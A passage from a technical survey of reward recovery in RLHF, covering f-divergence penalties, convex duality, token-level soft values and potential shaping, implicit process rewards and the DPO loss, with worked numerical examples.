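Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general condition called steepness, which also covers penalties other than f-divergences. A penalty is steep if its gradient grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Steepness also makes rewards recoverable in tasks with many steps, up to a larger set of equivalent rewards.

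Pipano and colleagues also show that the reward can be recovered even when the generator is not convex. Their example is f(u) = (log u)²/2, whose link, (log u)/u, tends to minus infinity as u approaches zero. The KKT conditions still hold at any optimum, so the reward can be recovered from an optimal policy. But the link rises only until u = e (about 2.718) and then declines, so it has no inverse, and two different ratios can correspond to the same reward.

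Without convexity, a policy may also fail to be optimal for its own implicit reward. Suppose that the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.1 each and a third 0.8, and that training raises the first two to 0.45 each. Their ratios are both 4.5, so their implicit rewards are equal. Changing their probabilities to 0.55 and 0.35 leaves the expected reward unchanged but reduces their contribution to the penalty from 0.226β to 0.224β. The original policy therefore meets the KKT conditions for its implicit reward but does not maximise the objective. This cannot happen with a convex generator, so the earlier result that every policy with full support is optimal for its own log ratio extends to other links when the generator is convex.

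### What a dropped response reveals

The chi-squared link equals −1 at zero, so the optimal policy under this penalty can give a response zero probability. In the example, this happens when β ≤ 0.7. At β = 0.5, the formula for an optimum that keeps all three responses would give A a ratio of −0.4, which is impossible. The KKT conditions instead give λ = 0.9 and the policy (0, 0.36, 0.64).

| Response | Ratio u | β f'(u) | β f'(u) + λ | True reward | μ |
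|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The recovered difference between C and B is 1, which is correct. For A, the relation gives a reward of 0.4 − μ, and an observer who sees only the policy knows only that μ ≥ 0. A's reward is therefore at most 0.4 on a scale where B's is 1, but it could equally be −50. The observer can infer that A is at least 0.6 worse than B, while the true gap is 1. If β is 0.2 or less, B's probability also falls to zero, and the observer learns only that A and B are both much worse than C.

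This loss of information would also damage preference training. Under the chi-squared link at β = 0.5, reproducing the labellers' choices requires ratios for A, B and C spaced 2 apart. Since the ratios must average 1 under the reference policy, A's would have to be −0.4, but a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Even a model that could represent every distribution, trained on unlimited data, therefore could not reproduce the preferences. Treating the missing μ as zero would imply that labellers choose B over A 64.6% of the time, when the true figure is 73.1%.

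Huang and colleagues wanted to keep the chi-squared penalty, for reasons to do with limited data, and solved this problem by adding the KL generator. The resulting link, u + log u, behaves like log u when u is small and like u when u is large. They show that any positive weight γ on the KL part is enough, which gives the link u + γ log u, but a small weight makes the optimal policy extreme. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the optimal policy in the example gives A a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. The relation recovers A's reward exactly from this probability, but only if training has pushed the probability down that far.

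Total variation loses more information. Its generator, |u − 1|/2, has a slope of −1/2 wherever the policy has lowered a probability and 1/2 wherever it has raised one, so the link has the same value however large the decrease or increase. At u = 1 the generator has a corner, where any slope between those two values is compatible with the KKT conditions. Moving one unit of probability from one response to another adds β to the penalty, however much the policy has already moved. The best response therefore takes all the probability of any response whose reward is more than β below its own, and the other responses keep their reference probabilities.

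At β = 1.5, for instance, the optimal policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7), from which we can infer that C's reward exceeds A's by at least 1.5 and B's by between 0 and 1.5. At β = 1, the reward gap between C and B equals the penalty per unit of probability moved, so any split between B and C that gives B at most 0.3 is equally good. Wang and colleagues leave total variation to future work.

### Links with a ceiling

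Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences satisfy the condition at zero, so rewards remain recoverable. However, their links have an upper limit, and the normaliser λ must be large enough to keep every response below it. Under forward KL, the inverse link is −1/s and exists only for negative s, so λ must exceed the highest reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the corresponding ranges for other penalties. With finitely many responses, a valid λ always exists, because the best response's ratio grows without limit as λ approaches the lower end of its range.

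A ceiling on the implicit reward limits how a policy can represent a large reward gap. Under reverse KL, doubling a response's policy-to-reference probability ratio always adds 0.693β to its implicit reward. Under forward KL, doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 adds 0.5β, but doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.0005β. Raising a response above its reference probability under forward KL can never add more than β, so a larger gap between two responses requires lowering the other response below its reference probability.

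The effect on the optimal policy is even stronger. For example, suppose the reference policy gives one response with reward 2 to a prompt once in a million times, and otherwise gives responses with reward 0. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities of the reward-2 response are as follows.

| Penalty | Optimal probability of the rare response |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 7.4 in a million |
| Chi-squared | 3 in a million |
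| Mixed chi-squared and KL | 2.2 in a million |
| Forward KL | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.84 |

Under forward KL, the marginal penalty for raising a response's probability rises from −β at u = 1 but never exceeds zero. The optimal policy therefore gives a substantial share of the probability to a response whose reward advantage exceeds β, no matter how rare it was. The same happens under Jensen–Shannon once the advantage exceeds 0.693β. If the reward of 2 were a reward model's mistake, either penalty would make a one-in-a-million response common.

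Penalties whose links grow quickly have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and R, the mixed penalty keeps every optimal ratio below roughly 1 + R/β, whereas the guaranteed limit under reverse KL is roughly exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 21 under the mixed penalty and about 485 million under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues use this difference to argue for χPO, their algorithm based on the mixed link.

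### One reward, several optimal policies

The optimal policies for the running example at β = 1 differ considerably.

| Penalty | f''(1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.248 | 0.556 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.150 | 0.390 | 0.460 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.813 |
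| Mixed chi-squared and KL | 2 | 0.326 | 0.335 | 0.339 |

Part of this variation comes from the strength of the penalties rather than their shape. Close to the reference policy, any smooth f-divergence is approximately f''(1)/2 times the average of (u − 1)², where f'' is the second derivative of the generator. By this measure, Jensen–Shannon is half as strong as reverse KL, and the mixed penalty is twice as strong. Doubling β for Jensen–Shannon gives the policy (0.187, 0.244, 0.569), and halving it for the mixed penalty gives (0.173, 0.345, 0.482). Both are much closer to the reverse KL policy than they were at the original β. Comparing generators at a single β therefore varies the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

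The remaining differences are due to shape. Compared with reverse KL, forward KL gives more probability to both the worst and the best response and less to the middle one, while chi-squared does the opposite. Applying the matching link to each policy still recovers both reward gaps as exactly 1. Applying the logarithm instead would give gaps of 0.55 and 1.34 for the forward KL policy, and 1.47 and 0.57 for the chi-squared policy.

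*EMA Policy Gradient* concludes that changing the penalty is equivalent to keeping reverse KL and transforming the reward. The transformed reward is β log (f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β), up to the offset. In the example, chi-squared with reward gaps of 1 and 1 gives the same policy as reverse KL with gaps of 1.47 and 0.57. Because λ depends on all the rewards for a prompt, the transformation differs between prompts. One cannot tell from the policy alone which penalty and reward produced it, so recovering the reward requires knowing the penalty as well as β and the reference policy.

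### Duality between rewards and policies

The highest achievable objective for a prompt is a function of the rewards. Call it V(r):

V(r) = max over π of [Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β D_f(π, π_ref)].

In convex analysis, a function defined by such a maximum is the convex conjugate of the penalty. Labbi and colleagues call V divided by β the f-softmax, and the policy that attains the maximum the f-softargmax. They use this construction to design policies that are easier to train. The same construction appears in supervised learning, where a classifier's scores take the place of rewards. *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to generalise the logistic loss, the standard loss for training language models to predict the next token.

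A maximum over all policies is awkward to compute, but the multiplier λ reduces it to a minimum over one number. For a fixed λ, a developer can drop the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 and choose each ratio separately. The best choice for one response involves the conjugate of the generator,

f*(s) = max over u ≥ 0 of [s u − f(u)],

evaluated at s = (r − λ)/β. Adding up the responses and choosing the λ that restores the missing requirement gives

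V(r) = min over λ of [λ + β E_ref f*((r − λ)/β)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (2019) sets up the same kind of calculation for a classifier that replaces the exponential with a related function, and likewise finds no general closed form for λ. For the KL penalty, f*(s) = exp(s − 1), and the minimum works out to β log Z(x), the value found earlier.

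We can check this in the chi-squared case at β = 1, where the conjugate is s + s²/2 for s ≥ −1. At λ = 0.7, the values of s are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, and the corresponding conjugate values are −0.455, 0.345 and 2.145. The average of the conjugate values with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.305, so V = 0.7 + 0.305 = 1.005, which matches the objective of the optimal policy.

The restriction to u ≥ 0 matters because below s = −1 the best ratio is zero and the chi-squared conjugate stays at −0.5. Reference tables often print the quadratic formula for all s, as *f-GRPO and Beyond* does for its version of chi-squared. In the example with β = 0.5, the restricted conjugate gives V = 1.27, the true optimum. The unrestricted formula gives 1.31, which a policy could reach only by giving response A a probability of −0.2.

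Two further facts make the duality useful for recovering rewards. The first is that the gradient of V with respect to the rewards is the optimal policy. Raising one response's reward by a small amount raises V by that amount times the response's probability. In the chi-squared example at β = 1, raising C's reward from 2 to 2.01 raises V from 1.0050 to 1.0096, which is 0.46 per unit of reward, the probability of C. The policy also adjusts to the new reward, but near an optimum this barely changes the objective. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem, and *Learning Energy Networks* (2022) notes that it yields a true gradient only if the penalty is strictly convex. Under total variation at β = 1, several policies are optimal, so V has a corner instead of a single slope.

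The other fact is that a policy is optimal for exactly the rewards in the penalty's subgradient at that policy, meaning the set of all slopes that the penalty has there within the space of distributions. If the policy gives every response positive probability and f is differentiable, this set contains β f'(u) and everything that differs from it by a constant. At the chi-squared policy (0, 0.36, 0.64) with β = 0.5, it contains every reward of the form (a, 1 + c, 2 + c) with a no greater than 0.4 + c. At a corner of the total variation penalty, it contains rewards with a range of gaps between responses. How precisely a policy determines its reward therefore depends on the shape of the penalty at that policy.

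Any other policy falls short of V, and the shortfall measures how far that policy is from the optimum. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) studies this shortfall as a loss function and relates it to Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent at another point. Under reverse KL, the shortfall is β KL(π || π*), as before. Under chi-squared, when the optimum gives every response positive probability, it is β/2 times the average under π_ref of the squared difference between π/π_ref and π*/π_ref. For the multiplicative formula in the example, the shortfall is 0.052, the difference between 1.005 and 0.953.

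Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use duality to train a policy for one group of people while guaranteeing a minimum average reward for another. They add the second group's reward, weighted by κ, to the first group's, and find κ by minimising a function of κ alone. With a KL penalty, this function is the average of β log Z(x) for the combined reward, minus κ times the required minimum. By the gradient rule for V, its slope in κ is the second group's average reward under the current policy minus the required minimum. They extend the method to other f-divergences under additional conditions.

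The offset matters here because it affects whether a policy meets an absolute minimum. Latham and Moharrami therefore require a reward scale with a specified zero point. They note that requiring a policy to improve on the reference policy by a given amount would avoid the problem, since the offset adds equally to the average reward of both.

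## Rewards for single tokens and reasoning steps

Under a KL penalty, the relation between policy and reward holds for single tokens as well as whole responses. A token's log ratio equals the reward on that token plus the change the token makes to the best result still achievable. Adding up the log ratios over a whole response cancels these changes except for an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the sum is the total reward minus that amount.

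### Soft values

In the token-level problem, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s gives the next state, s′. Each token can have a reward r(s, a), and the reward of the response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The running example fits this setup if each of its three responses is two tokens long.

| Response | First token | Second token | Reference probability | Reward |
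|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | full stop | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Yes | perhaps | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 |
| C | Yes | certainly | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 |

We can solve this problem backwards. The choice of the last token is a one-step problem, so the earlier result applies: the best achievable objective is β log Z for that prefix. This number then acts as an extra reward for the token that led to the prefix. Repeating the step back to the prompt gives three equations:

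Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over all next tokens a,

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β),

where V is zero once the response is complete. V(s) is the soft value of a prefix, meaning the highest expected future reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve from there. Q(s, a) is the same quantity after committing to token a. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the KL-regularised Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions where this one has the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

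In the example, with β = 1 and the reward given on the last token, the value after "No" is 0. The value after "Yes" is log(0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4 × 7.389) = 1.523. The value of the prompt is log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.587) = 1.027, which is the log Z found earlier.

### Adding up the log ratios

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives the relation for a single token:

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

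In the sum over a response, the value of every intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt and the value at the end, which is zero, survive this telescoping. The token probabilities multiply to the probability of the response, so

β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x).

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in Lemma C.3 of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, as a step towards XPO, an algorithm that adds exploration to DPO. The formula is the same as the response-level one, with V(x) in place of β log Z(x), but the proof also covers rewards that arrive partway through a response.

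Xie and colleagues also give a version for policies that are not optimal. If a developer builds a policy from a guess at Q, the sum of log ratios gains one extra term per token. This term is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation under that guess. They describe DPO as approximating the optimal Q in the sense that fitting the summed log ratios to preferences drives the summed Bellman errors towards a constant for each prompt.

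The lemma requires that the current state and action determine the next state. This is true of text, because appending a token has only one possible result, but not of conversations with people or of many software environments. Suppose an assistant must ask a fixed question, and the user's unpredictable reply determines whether the reward is 0 or 2. The assistant has no choice, so its log ratio is 0 in both cases, even though the rewards differ. Xie and colleagues therefore consider the unmodified DPO objective unsuitable for environments with random transitions.

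### Why a log ratio is an advantage

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of taking the action in state s minus the value of s itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that a token's log ratio is exactly this advantage. The advantage can differ from the token's reward, even in sign. The last column of the table below shows a second way to assign rewards to tokens.

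| Token | Log ratio | Reward, all on the last token | Reward, partly on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.496 | 0 | 1 |
| perhaps (after Yes) | −0.523 | 1 | 0 |
| certainly (after Yes) | 0.477 | 2 | 1 |

When all the reward is on the last token, "Yes" has a reward of 0 but a positive log ratio, because it can lead to the two better responses. "Perhaps" has a reward of 1 but a negative log ratio, because the prefix before it already had a value of 1.523.

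The two placements give the same total for every response, the same optimal policy and the same log ratios. They differ by potential shaping, a change of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero for complete responses. Here Φ is 1 after "Yes" and 0 elsewhere. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such changes leave the optimal policies of ordinary reinforcement learning problems unaffected. The log ratio is itself a shaped version of the true reward, with Φ equal to the soft value V.

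Rafailov and colleagues use shaping to extend the original DPO paper's equivalence classes. Their Theorem 1 states that every class of token rewards contains one of the form β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). DPO can therefore find the optimal policy for any token-level reward, provided that both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to completion. It does not necessarily recover the token rewards themselves, because each prefix in a text can arise in only one way, so any redistribution of reward within responses that preserves their totals is a potential shaping. The optimal policy determines each response's total reward, up to the offset, but not how that total was divided among the tokens.

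### When the rewards can be recovered

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the general form of this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, for problems with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Given any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with v as its value function. Intuitively, with n states and k actions, the reward function has nk values, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves one free number per state, or one per possible prefix in a language model.

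A second agent with the same reward can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that two policies usually determine the reward up to a single constant if the agents discount the future at different rates or act in sufficiently different environments. In the example, the original agent, which does not discount, says "Yes" 82% of the time whether all the reward arrives on the last token or "Yes" itself carries a reward of 1. If a second agent counts reward on the second token at half its value, its optimal policy says "Yes" 68% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second. However, RLHF normally produces a single policy with no discounting, so it lacks this second source of information.

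Assuming the reward stays the same over time does not help either. For problems of fixed length, Cao and colleagues prove that recovering the reward under this assumption requires every state to be reachable after some common number of steps. Text fails this condition because, for example, a five-token prefix can occur only at step five.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend these results to infinite and continuous sets of states and actions. They prove that a change to the reward leaves the optimal behaviour the same if and only if it is a potential shaping, apart from changes in situations that arise with probability zero. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error excludes differences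 in the weights that amount to potential shaping, which more data cannot reveal.

### Earlier forms of the relation

Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from an optimal controller. The version of this inverse problem closest to DPO is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In this model, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is the formula for π* with β = 1 and a reference policy that is uniform over sequences.

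Todorov's work on linearly solvable control, from 2006, contains the same Bellman equation with a KL cost for departing from a system's passive behaviour. Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)/β) turns that equation into

z(s) = Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) z(s′),

which is linear in z. The 4.587 in the example is the z of the prefix "Yes", and Z(x) is the z of the prompt.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved from entropy to general convex penalties on each choice of action. If Ω is the penalty in a state and Ω′(a) its derivative with respect to the probability of action a, then a policy is optimal for the reward

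r(s, a) = Ω′(a) − (average of Ω′ under the policy) + Ω.

With this reward, the value of every state is zero, so an agent that considers only the current step would still behave optimally. The formula reduces to β log(π/π_ref) for a KL penalty, but for other penalties its last two terms vary from state to state.

### Why KL is special

Those extra terms matter because most penalties on a whole response, unlike KL, do not split into penalties on its tokens. The chain rule for logarithms makes the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equal to the sum of the divergences at each token, weighted by how often the policy reaches each prefix. For the optimal policy in the example, the first token contributes 0.223. The second contributes 0.121 after "Yes", which the policy writes 82.1% of the time, so the total is 0.223 + 0.821 × 0.121 ≈ 0.323. Calculating the divergence directly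 from the response probabilities gives the same total.

The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is 0.374 when computed from the response probabilities, but 0.206 + 0.821 × 0.124 = 0.308 when computed token by token with the same weights. A developer who penalises the divergence per token is therefore solving a different problem from one who penalises it per response, and the same policy implies different rewards in the two cases.

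| Penalty, with β = 1 | Reward of B minus A | Reward of C minus B |
|---|---|---|
| KL, on responses or on tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, on responses | 0.615 | 1.672 |
| Chi-squared, on tokens | 0.752 | 1.018 |

Adding up β f'(u) over the tokens gives neither chi-squared answer. It puts B ahead of A by 0.877, because it omits the terms that Jeon and colleagues' formula includes. The token-level answer also depends on how the tokeniser divides text. If it encoded each of the three responses as one token, the last row of the table would match the row above it. Under KL, the implied reward of a response doesn't depend on how the text is divided.

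The f-DPO loss of Wang and colleagues uses the probability ratio of the whole response, so its implicit reward corresponds to an f-divergence penalty on whole responses. Reinforcement learning that applied the same f-divergence separately at each token would generally have a different optimal policy.

### Credit and search in DPO models

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that a DPO model assigns credit to the right tokens, although its training data only rank whole responses. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log ratios changed mainly at the tokens of these errors, as the theory predicts for tokens that make every continuation worse. But the evidence consists of a few hand-picked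 examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

Their second test concerned search. Some decoding methods train a separate value function to find partial responses with high reward. The token relation implies that partial responses have the same order whether they are ranked by their probability under the optimal policy or by the reward so far, minus the part of the KL penalty that penalises tokens unlikely under the reference model, plus the value of the current prefix. Searching for probable text under an ideal DPO model would therefore find the same responses without a value function.

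Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step and extends all of them. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five beams raised the win rate against the summaries human labellers preferred by 10–15% over the ordinary DPO model. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpreted this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The equivalence between probability and value holds for the optimal policy, and a search with more beams is more likely to find responses where the trained model differs from that policy.

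The relation also explains why Mitchell and colleagues could steer a large model with the log ratios of a small fine-tuned one. Those ratios act as an advantage function at each token.

### Rewards from supervised fine-tuning and logits

Supervised fine-tuning can also be written as reward learning. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward that minimises the gap between the best achievable objective, which includes an entropy bonus, and the demonstrations' average reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that searching over rewards of the form β log p, where p is a policy's probability for an action, has the same solutions as maximum-likelihood training of p. For these rewards the best achievable objective is zero, so the gap is the demonstrations' average value of −β log p, which is the usual fine-tuning loss multiplied by β. The equivalence holds for any finite set of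 demonstrations.

Subtracting β log π_ref translates this reward to a problem with a KL penalty and gives the familiar log ratio. The theorem supports the claim that fine-tuned models contain rewards better than the identity alone does, because it connects the reward to the loss that training minimises. Under this reward, a good response is still one that resembles the demonstrations, so a mistake that their writers often made would receive a high reward.

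A reward can also be read from a model's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, each Q function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so treating the logits as Q values gives a reward for every token. However, adding the same number to all the logits at one prefix can change these rewards without changing the model's output. Adding 5 to every logit after "Yes" would lower the reward of "Yes" by 5 and raise the rewards of the next tokens "perhaps" and "certainly" by 5. These shifts do not change the fine-tuning loss, so the loss gives no reason to trust one allocation of reward across tokens over another.

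### Process rewards without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Step labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic labelling method, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the right answer. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations.

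Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid the step labels. They train a language model π_θ so that its log ratio for a whole solution predicts whether the answer is correct, then use the log ratios of single steps as process rewards. Their Proposition 3.1 says what the running total of log ratios means after t tokens:

Σ β log ratios up to t = β log E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β)],

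where r_θ(y) is the log ratio of the whole response, multiplied by β, and the average runs over the reference policy's continuations of the prefix. In the example, the running total after "Yes" is 0.496. The two possible final scores are −0.027 and 0.973, with an ordinary average of 0.373, so the running total lies between the average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always does.

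Like the identity for whole responses, the proposition holds for any pair of language models. It guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole solution.

The main experiment used 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the reference model and the starting point for training. It compared four training losses, with β set to 0.05. The test was best-of-N selection on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem, and the reward model chose the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives the average accuracy over these nine settings.

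| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO loss | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA loss | 49.4 |
| Best existing open model tested | 49.1 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 47.8 |
| Implicit, KTO loss | 45.7 |
| AutoPSV, same training problems | 45.7 |

The cross-entropy version used about 1/39 of the computation that Math-Shepherd needed for data collection and training. The gains in accuracy are smaller, and one of the four losses did no better than the weaker baseline. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve it, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

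Selecting solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log probabilities, without any reward training, reached 45.8%, against an average of 39.1% for single solutions. So more than half of the gain came from information already in the model. Yuan and colleagues also tested the trained reward models as ordinary policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems, but the DPO version, the best selector, solved only 25.8%, and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. The KTO version, the worst selector, solved 46.6%. This is consistent with the identity, because a policy's accuracy depends on its scores for everything it might write, while best-of-N selection depends only on its scores for solutions that another model has already written.

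The lost offset causes another problem for the cross-entropy loss, which treats σ(r_θ(y)) as the probability that a solution is correct. Probability ratios must average 1 under the reference policy, so if that policy solves a problem 90% of the time, the ratios of correct solutions can average at most 1.11. At β = 0.05, their average implicit reward is then at most 0.005, which corresponds to a 50.1% chance of being correct. The model can still rank good solutions above bad ones, but σ(r_θ(y)) cannot in general give the probability that a solution is correct.

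### Implicit rewards during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these step scores to train a policy. Its method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model: the policy, the implicit reward model and the fixed reference. In each round, the policy writes several solutions per problem, a checker marks the final answers, and a filter removes some problems based on the policy's accuracy. The reward model scores every token by its log ratio and then trains on the new marks with the cross-entropy loss. The policy update combines the token scores with the marks. The reward model needs only marked answers, so it can keep learning as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues found this updating essential.

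The finished model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 48.9 on mathematics benchmarks, 16.7 points above its fine-tuned starting point, according to Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* page. Most of that gain cannot be attributed specifically to implicit rewards, because reinforcement learning on the marks alone also improves a model. Cui and colleagues report a 6.9% improvement over that baseline and 2.5 times its sample efficiency. The model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with about a tenth of the data, but their training also differed in many other ways.

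Potential shaping suggests that the better sample efficiency could come from less noise in the policy gradient. Without discounting, the log ratios from token t onwards add up to the learned score of the whole solution minus the running total before t. That running total depends only on the prefix, and subtracting a function of the prefix doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update. The token scores therefore give the same expected update as the learned score for the whole solution, but with a different amount of noise. Any difference in the final optimum would have to come from discounting or from disagreement between the learned score and the checker.

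Other researchers object to adding up step rewards at all. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method based on the premise that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps that are scored too highly. Undiscounted log ratios partly avoid this problem because they always sum to the learned score of the whole response, but a policy can still exploit errors in that score.

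*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on a sum or average gives every step equal credit, whichever step caused the failure. This is true of log ratios within a single solution, because the loss pushes the log probabilities of all its tokens equally. Differences between steps emerge when correct and incorrect solutions start with the same text, because the pushes on that text cancel. Long solutions rarely share much text, so the model usually has to generalise from similar steps.

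Their alternative estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and gives the most suspect prefixes the greatest weight in the prediction for the whole solution. Using only the most suspect prefix failed in preliminary tests because the model learned to judge the complete solution and gave every earlier step the same uninformative score. With the softer weighting, Jia and colleagues report better results than earlier outcome-trained models, both at locating errors in mathematical solutions and at best-of-N selection. Part of the disagreement is about what a step score should measure. An advantage measures how much a step changes the probability of success, so a false step that the model reliably corrects later may have an advantage near zero, even though a model trained to find errors should flag it.

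*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that act over several turns. It uses the policy from the previous update as the reference and fits the summed log ratios to comparisons between whole attempts at a task. According to Xie and colleagues' analysis, those sums equal total reward minus a constant only if the environment responds predictably. When a website or a user responds at random, an attempt can win the comparison by luck even though none of its actions were better, and training then assigns those actions higher rewards.

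## The view that no separate reward model is needed

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons and then searches for the optimal policy for it. Under a KL penalty, the search seems redundant because each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy's log ratios give the reward. A developer who writes the reward as a log ratio and fits it to the comparisons finds the optimal policy at the same time. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this argument.

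The argument is about accuracy as well as convenience. PPO only approximates the optimal policy for its reward model, so its optimisation errors add to the errors in the reward model. A DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward throughout training, so the only errors are those in that reward. DPO also needs fewer networks. PPO usually keeps four in memory (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that predicts rewards to reduce noise) and has to generate new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and it trains on existing responses.

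### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from the loss for an explicit reward model, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Writing both rewards as log ratios plus the offset gives

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = [β log u_w + β log Z(x)] − [β log u_l + β log Z(x)] = β log u_w − β log u_l,

where u_w and u_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The offset cancels, which leaves the DPO loss,

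−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

averaged over the comparisons. Computing it takes the log probabilities of two responses under two models, and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it.

In the running example, suppose a labeller preferred C to A, and let β = 1. The table gives the loss on this comparison for four policies discussed earlier.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implicit reward of C minus A | Loss | Weight |
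|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reversed labels (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −1.030 | 1.335 | 0.737 |
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| A and C exchanged (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.833 | 0.148 | 0.138 |
| Optimal (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Training normally starts at the reference policy, where the loss on every comparison is log 2, or 0.693. The optimal policy has a loss of 0.127, the same as a reward model that scores C two points higher than the alternative.

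The last column comes from the gradient of the loss, which for one comparison is

−β w [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)], with w = σ(β log u_l − β log u_w).

A training step therefore raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, by an amount proportional to the weight w. This weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, that a labeller would prefer the rejected response. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one.

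This weight determines where training stops. At the optimum, labellers choose C over A in 88.1% of comparisons, and each of these widens the gap with weight 0.119. They choose A in the other 11.9%, and each of these narrows the gap with weight 0.881, so the two effects cancel. If every comparison had the same weight, the gap would grow without limit because labellers choose C more often. Rafailov and colleagues tested an unweighted loss and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

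### The 2023 experiments

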